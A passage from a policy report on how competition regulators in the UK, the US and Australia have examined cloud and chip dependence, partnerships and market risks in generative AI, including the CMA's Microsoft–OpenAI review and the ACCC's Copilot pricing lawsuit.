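The CMA's hardest case was Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. The CMA started looking into it in December 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him within days. Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and any OpenAI employee who wanted to follow him. The CMA suspected that Microsoft might have moved from influencing OpenAI to controlling it.

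The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) concluded that Microsoft influenced the events surrounding Sam Altman's dismissal and return but did not drive them. OpenAI's board gave Microsoft less than an hour's notice before announcing the dismissal. Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support, but most of OpenAI's staff had also threatened to resign.

The evidence on compute was more troubling. The CMA found that Microsoft's hold over OpenAI's computing power let it put significant pressure on OpenAI. Microsoft's conduct had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its products and to work with some companies that used other clouds, although the published text omits what Microsoft did. In 2023 OpenAI asked Microsoft about a proposed collaboration with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product, and the collaboration did not go ahead.

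This is stronger evidence of harm from depending on one cloud provider than anything the FTC staff could publish. But it concerns pressure on Microsoft's own partner and doesn't show that Microsoft withheld compute from other developers.

Other evidence pointed to OpenAI's independence. OpenAI had raised money from new investors, agreed to put ChatGPT on Apple's devices, and launched a business version of ChatGPT aimed at Microsoft's customers. In January 2025 Microsoft gave up part of its exclusivity, which allowed OpenAI to pursue the Stargate data-centre project. The CMA decided that Microsoft had a "high degree of material influence" over OpenAI but did not control its policy.

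The review had taken 15 months, and the CMA announced its decision one day after formally opening the inquiry. TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft’s $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay* reports that critics suggested government pressure on regulators to promote growth had affected the result. The CMA instead attributed its decision to the recent fall in OpenAI's reliance on Microsoft for compute. The delay may still have affected the result, because before January 2025 the CMA would have had to weigh a fully exclusive arrangement.

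### Why no jurisdiction does not mean no harm

The CMA said its OpenAI decision did not mean that the partnership raised no competition concerns. Its jurisdiction depends on control, size and timing, and a deal that falls outside it can still harm competition. Suppose a developer with £60 million in UK sales agrees to buy all its compute from one cloud provider. The developer may fall below the turnover threshold, and the provider may have no say in how it is run, yet rival providers have lost an important customer. In the Amazon case, the CMA stopped once the deal had failed the size tests, so it reached no view on competition.

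In 2019 the CMA saw no reason to investigate Microsoft's original investment in OpenAI, because the industry was young and OpenAI sold nothing in the UK. When Microsoft told the agency about its new agreement in February 2023, officials decided that Microsoft had probably had material influence over OpenAI since 2019 and that the new agreement did not change this. By then it was too late to challenge that influence. If a partnership attracts no attention while it is small, the time for merger review can pass before it becomes important, and the CMA would then have to rely on its other powers.

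### New leadership and new terms

Ferguson became chair of the FTC on 20 January 2025, three days after the report came out. *FTC Report on the Artificial Intelligence Sector Illuminates Future Enforcement* (2025), by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, treated his and Holyoak's statements as a guide to what the agency would do next. Seven months later, *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025), by another law firm, Troutman Pepper Locke, still treated the significance of the FTC's report as uncertain.

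The FTC kept examining AI under its new leadership. According to press reports in early 2025, it was continuing a broad antitrust investigation of Microsoft, begun under Khan, that included the company's cloud and AI businesses. In September 2025 the agency used its 6(b) power on AI again, ordering seven companies, including Alphabet, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they protect children who use chatbots as companions. That study concerns consumer protection and does not follow up on the questions about partnerships.

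Meanwhile, Microsoft and OpenAI rewrote their deal. Under the January 2025 terms, Microsoft had the right of first refusal on OpenAI's new computing capacity and remained the only cloud provider for OpenAI's API. In October 2025 they announced that Microsoft had given up the right of first refusal. Microsoft received a stake of about 27% in OpenAI's restructured business, and OpenAI agreed to buy a further $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. A week later, OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon.

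Anthropic also spread its computing business more widely. Amazon had been announced as its primary training partner in November 2024, when it invested a second $4 billion. In October 2025 Anthropic agreed to use up to a million of Google's AI chips. The next month it committed to spend $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft promised to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic.

These 2025 agreements weaken the argument that a developer becomes locked in to a single cloud provider, since both developers could now buy from several. They do less to reduce the concern about rivals' access to compute, because all three of the largest cloud providers had invested in Anthropic or promised to, and a start-up competing with Anthropic would probably have to rent chips from one of them.

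## The Australian inquiry's account of generative AI

The ACCC came to generative AI by way of the companies it was already studying. In 2023 it reported on how large platforms were expanding into new markets, and its chair, Gina Cass-Gottlieb, drew attention to their "critical role" in developing AI and cloud computing, according to FST Media's *ACCC new competition laws needed in response to expansion of digital platforms*. In its December 2024 report on search engines, the ACCC concluded that AI might help smaller companies challenge Google but had made little difference so far, and that Google and Microsoft were well placed to add AI to their own search engines.

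The final report included a section on generative AI, between cloud computing and online gaming. By then the ACCC had spent eight years on three inquiries into digital platforms, which produced 14 reports and 35 recommendations, according to Clifford Chance's *From Inquiry to Action* (2025). The ACCC called its work on AI a "preliminary analysis". On competition, it set out to report the risks that authorities in other countries had identified and the concerns that companies and other groups had raised in submissions. It said it would need to study generative AI in Australia further before it could conclude how strong competition was or what threatened it.

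The ACCC took its diagrams of model training and of how companies divide up the supply chain from the CMA, and its list of risks from authorities in Europe, North America and Japan. Some submissions came from Australian organisations, such as the public broadcasters ABC and SBS, but Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft made many of the longest arguments.

### Microsoft's defence of partnerships

The ACCC defined partnership broadly. Besides the cloud deals that the FTC had studied, it included licences for training data, such as OpenAI's agreement with News Corp, reportedly worth more than US$250 million over five years. It also included distribution deals, such as the one that put Google's AI features on Samsung's phones.

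Microsoft told the inquiry that for companies unable to proceed alone, including Microsoft, "partnerships and investments are a crucial path to ensuring continued innovation". The ACCC agreed that partnerships could help competition by giving developers resources they lacked. It answered the rest of Microsoft's argument by listing what other authorities had done, including the CMA's merger reviews and the FTC's study. Brazil's competition authority had opened several investigations. Andreas Mundt, the head of Germany's competition authority, had warned that some cooperation agreements might in effect be mergers.

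This list is better evidence of regulators' concern than of harm, since the CMA had closed all five cases without blocking a deal. It also doesn't fully address Microsoft's point, which was about why a developer might want a partner, while the authorities were worried about what the partner might do once it had influence. Both can be true of the same deal. The ACCC would have had to examine the contracts to find out which mattered more, but it relied on company announcements, press reports and the FTC's findings.

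### Chips and clouds

The main risk the ACCC described in the infrastructure layer was that developers might not get enough compute. The Software & Information Industry Association, an American trade body, submitted that this was already an obstacle to building models and applications. Amazon submitted that established providers were expanding supply to meet demand. The ACCC also cited Australia's Chief Scientist, who noted in 2023 that a few companies and jurisdictions, notably the US, China and the EU, held most of the necessary computing resources, and that smaller countries might struggle to get access.

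While the ACCC was finishing its report, the Chinese developer DeepSeek claimed to have pre-trained its V3 model for less than US$5.6 million, using 2,048 Nvidia chips of a slower type. The ACCC thought such methods might lower the barrier for newcomers. But it also noted that the US$5.6 million covered only the computing for pre-training, and that one analyst put the full cost of developing DeepSeek's next model at US$2.6 billion.

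The most specific allegations concerned Nvidia. According to press reports, the US Department of Justice and the European Commission were examining whether the company tied its chips to its networking equipment. The US inquiry reportedly also covered claims that Nvidia charged more, or sold fewer chips, to customers who bought from its competitors. Neither authority had made a finding when the ACCC wrote its report.

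Much of the final report's reasoning about compute is in its cloud section. The ACCC found that Amazon, Microsoft and Google were the major cloud providers in Australia too, and that each sells services at several levels of the cloud business. A new competitor would need a great deal of money. The French competition authority had estimated that a dedicated data centre would cost €500 million to €700 million, and the ACCC noted that centres built for AI reportedly cost far more.

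The ACCC argued that weak competition in cloud services could harm AI developers through higher prices, less innovation and self-preferencing. Generative AI might also weaken competition in cloud services, because exclusive partnerships with developers can strengthen the largest cloud providers. The ACCC also noted some opposing forces: Nvidia had started its own cloud service, Meta was releasing models that anyone could download, and Apple was designing AI to run on its own devices.

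Market share matters more when customers cannot easily leave. The ACCC identified several obstacles to switching cloud providers: fees for moving data out, services that do not work with another provider's, engineers trained on one provider's system, and minimum-spend agreements. For example, a hypothetical developer has agreed to spend $10 million a year with one provider, which covers all the compute it needs. If it accepts another provider's offer to do $3 million of that work for $2 million, it still owes the first provider the full $10 million, so its total bill rises to $12 million.

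The evidence that such agreements cause harm was weak. The CMA had provisionally found that they were widespread and influenced customers' choices but did not harm competition in their current form. Amazon told the ACCC that barriers to switching were "not detectable empirically" and that customers chose a provider separately for each task. The ACCC replied that choosing this way was little help to a customer who wanted to move a task already running on one cloud, and said it would need further analysis to establish whether Australian customers behaved as Amazon described.

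### Data, skills and users

Data was the most disputed issue at the model layer. Amazon and two American policy groups, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation and the International Center for Law and Economics, argued that it was not a barrier to entry. They pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic had trained successful models without large private collections because so much material was publicly available.

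The ACCC replied that newcomers might not have the same opportunity. Many website owners had begun to block the programs that collect training data, and the research group Epoch AI had predicted that developers could exhaust public human-written text as early as 2026. The French authority had also said that public data might be of poor quality or legally risky, and that it gives no developer an advantage because every competitor can use it. Newcomers could license data instead, but companies had told the CMA that the largest technology firms might secure exclusive licences.

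Some techniques reduce the need for data. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, which Microsoft described as a cheap way to make models that are often equally powerful. But a group representing Australian schools and colleges on copyright matters pointed out that many AI companies forbid customers to use a model's output to build a competing model. The ACCC concluded that these techniques might help companies making specialised models, but that it was unclear whether they helped anyone trying to build a general-purpose model at the frontier.

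The ABC, SBS and the journalists' and performers' union complained that large platforms had changed their terms of service so that they could train AI on whatever creators posted without paying for it, and that creators relied on those platforms too much to leave. SBS also feared that AI products trained on its material would one day compete with it. The ACCC wrote that, given how much data developers scrape from the internet, it did not seem practicable for all of them to comply with their privacy obligations.

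The evidence on skilled staff was mixed. The Software & Information Industry Association said a shortage was a barrier in Australia, while Google said the pool of talent was growing there and abroad. The FTC had worried that employers might use non-compete clauses to keep AI specialists, but the CMA and the European Commission had found little sign that such clauses were common in the industry.

The ACCC also discussed the data feedback loop that the CMA had described and that the FTC and the European Commission had also raised. The loop would favour a company such as Meta, which can add AI to WhatsApp, a service with nearly three billion monthly users. The ACCC said only that the strength of this effect might determine whether the market tipped towards one or a few companies.

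Open models can weaken these advantages, because a newcomer can build on them without paying for the original training. Meta and Microsoft made this argument. The FTC and the Portuguese competition authority had warned, however, that a company might offer open models to attract developers and later close them. Meta's Llama 3 licence prohibited customers from using the model to improve other large language models. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the best open models were 5 to 22 months behind the best closed ones, so a company relying on open models might always be behind.

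### Applications and the products people already use

The Japan Fair Trade Commission (JFTC) raised the most distinctive risk in the application layer, which is that as people rely more on AI for decisions, a company could design its model to recommend its own products. The ACCC gave the example of a shopping assistant in a dominant online store that suggests the store's own brand even when a competitor's product suits the customer better. This would be harder to notice than an unfair ranking in ordinary search results, because the customer may see only one answer.

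Other risks involved the products through which people reach AI. The French authority had described a phone maker building its own AI tools into the operating system, so that customers had to take both. The ACCC noted that an app store could rank its owner's chatbot above others, and it had raised a similar concern in 2022 about Apple's treatment of its own apps. It accepted that customers often like integrated AI tools, and that integration can help competition. For example, Microsoft might become a stronger competitor to Google by adding Copilot to its Bing search engine and Edge browser.

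The ACCC examined the 50 apps with the most monthly users in Australia in October 2024 and found that 17 already offered generative AI features to Australian consumers. Companies were testing or introducing such features in another seven, in Australia or overseas. This new evidence about the Australian market shows how many established products could introduce people to AI, but not how many people used the features or whether any rival lost customers as a result.

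The ACCC quoted the JFTC's view that the whole market was "structurally prone to lock-in", because customers face costs in changing suppliers at every layer. SBS described a hypothetical organisation that used Amazon's cloud and found that other companies' AI services were incompatible with it. Amazon submitted that its catalogue let customers choose among several companies' models and switch between them. The ACCC reported that no submission identified a specific case in Australia of a company unduly restricting switching or interoperability in generative AI, which is probably the most important limit on its analysis.

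The last risk concerned prices in other industries. The US Department of Justice had sued RealPage, whose software used landlords' private data to recommend rents, for helping the landlords avoid competing. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation argued that existing competition law could deal with such cases. The ACCC was less confident, because if competing algorithms each learn separately that high prices are profitable, there may be no agreement between the companies for a court to find unlawful.

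### What the consumer survey added

The ACCC's other new evidence came from a Lonergan Research survey of 3,075 Australians aged 14 and over, conducted in October and November 2024. The survey's percentages are based on different groups of respondents.

| Finding | Share | Base |
|---|---|---|
| Had heard of at least one generative AI tool | 84% | All respondents |
| Had used one in the past six months | 59% | Those who had heard of one |
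| Had at least one concern about generative AI | 96% | All respondents |
| Wanted companies to seek consent before training AI on consumers' data | 83% | All respondents |
| Wanted Meta to let Australians opt out of such training | 89% | All respondents |
| Paid for ChatGPT | 6% | ChatGPT users (1,016 people) |
| Paid for Copilot | 15% | Copilot users (267 people) |
| Paid for Gemini | 11% | Gemini users (155 people) |

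Together, the first two rows show that about half of all respondents had recently used generative AI. ChatGPT was much more widely used than the other tools. The ACCC said that 41% of recent AI users had used ChatGPT, but that figure fits the sample numbers only if it is the share of everyone who had heard of an AI tool. Among people who had used one, the share was about two-thirds.

The most common worries were scams and privacy, each mentioned by 65% of respondents. These answers are useful for privacy and consumer policy but do not measure market power. Many respondents were also still unsure of the subject, as 35% did not really know what "generative artificial intelligence" meant and another 9% had never heard the phrase.

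The low number of paying users matters more for competition. Inference costs grow with use, and the large platforms had warned investors that significant AI revenue might be years away. A company with a profitable cloud, advertising or software business can bear losses for longer than a start-up. The ACCC expected companies to recover their costs through subscriptions, more advertising or higher prices for existing products.

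Microsoft had already chosen the last of these. It added Copilot to its Microsoft 365 office software and raised the price of a personal subscription in Australia from A$109 to A$159 a year. Subscribers could keep the old price by moving to a "Classic" plan without Copilot, but Microsoft's emails about the increase did not mention this plan. Customers said the option appeared only when they tried to cancel. The ACCC's report includes a screenshot of one of the emails.

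### Monitoring before regulation

In Recommendation 5, the ACCC said it should keep monitoring emerging technologies under the proposed digital competition regime, with compulsory powers to obtain information. It did not ask the government to regulate generative AI straight away. It also recommended making the Digital Platform Regulators Forum permanent, where it works with the Australian regulators for privacy, online safety and communications.

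The information powers are the important part of Recommendation 5. The ACCC's power to demand documents for the inquiry expired with it, and without a replacement the ACCC would have to keep relying on public sources and other countries' investigations. New powers would let it ask cloud providers what Australian developers pay, how long they wait for chips, and how often they switch providers. Monitoring alone would not let it change a company's conduct.

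The regime would let the government designate powerful platforms and impose binding codes on particular services. The ACCC first recommended such codes in 2022. In December 2023 the government accepted that existing competition law was not enough and supported a new regime in principle. A year later it began consulting on the details, proposing to start with app marketplaces and ad tech, the systems companies use to buy, sell and place online advertising.

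The ACCC probably chose this order because of the evidence it had. It had studied app marketplaces and ad tech for years and could name the conduct that a code should prevent. For AI, it had a list of possible harms, most of them from abroad, and no confirmed Australian case. A code based on that list might have prohibited the wrong things, especially in a market that DeepSeek had unsettled within a few weeks. Rules for app marketplaces could still help AI companies, for instance by preventing a store owner from ranking its own chatbot above a competitor's.

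### After the final report

In its AI snapshot later in 2025, the ACCC repeated its concern that building AI into existing products might make customers less able or willing to switch. It extended its earlier warning about pricing algorithms to AI agents, which might collude even if nobody had programmed or intended them to. It also described "ghost" websites that use AI-generated images to pose as local businesses, and sellers who use AI to make products look better than they are.

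The snapshot did not change the ACCC's position on regulation. The ACCC promised to keep monitoring AI and to act under existing law where appropriate. It again urged the government to introduce the digital competition regime, which was still only a proposal.

Parliament had meanwhile changed merger law. Since 1 January 2026, companies have had to notify the ACCC of acquisitions above certain thresholds and wait for approval before completing them. Notification was previously voluntary. One threshold applies if the companies have combined Australian turnover of at least A$200 million and the deal is worth at least A$250 million worldwide. This threshold suits AI better than a test based only on the target's turnover, because it can cover the purchase of a valuable start-up with few Australian sales.

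Many AI partnerships would probably still not require notification. The duty to notify covers acquisitions of shares and assets, but generally not share purchases that bring no control. Amazon's non-voting stake in Anthropic would therefore be unlikely to require notification. Microsoft reportedly paid US$650 million in its deal with Inflection, well above the value threshold, but it is uncertain whether hiring a company's staff and licensing its models would count as acquiring its assets.

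The ACCC's most direct action on generative AI has come under consumer law. In October 2025 it sued Microsoft in the Federal Court over the Microsoft 365 price increases it had described in its report. It alleged that Microsoft had misled about 2.7 million Australian subscribers by suggesting that they had to accept Copilot at the higher price or cancel, without telling them about the Classic plan. The following month Microsoft apologised to subscribers and offered refunds to those who switched to that plan. To win this claim, the ACCC has to show that Microsoft's messages, which it had been collecting since January 2025, were misleading. It does not need to prove that Microsoft has market power or that Copilot's competitors lost business.
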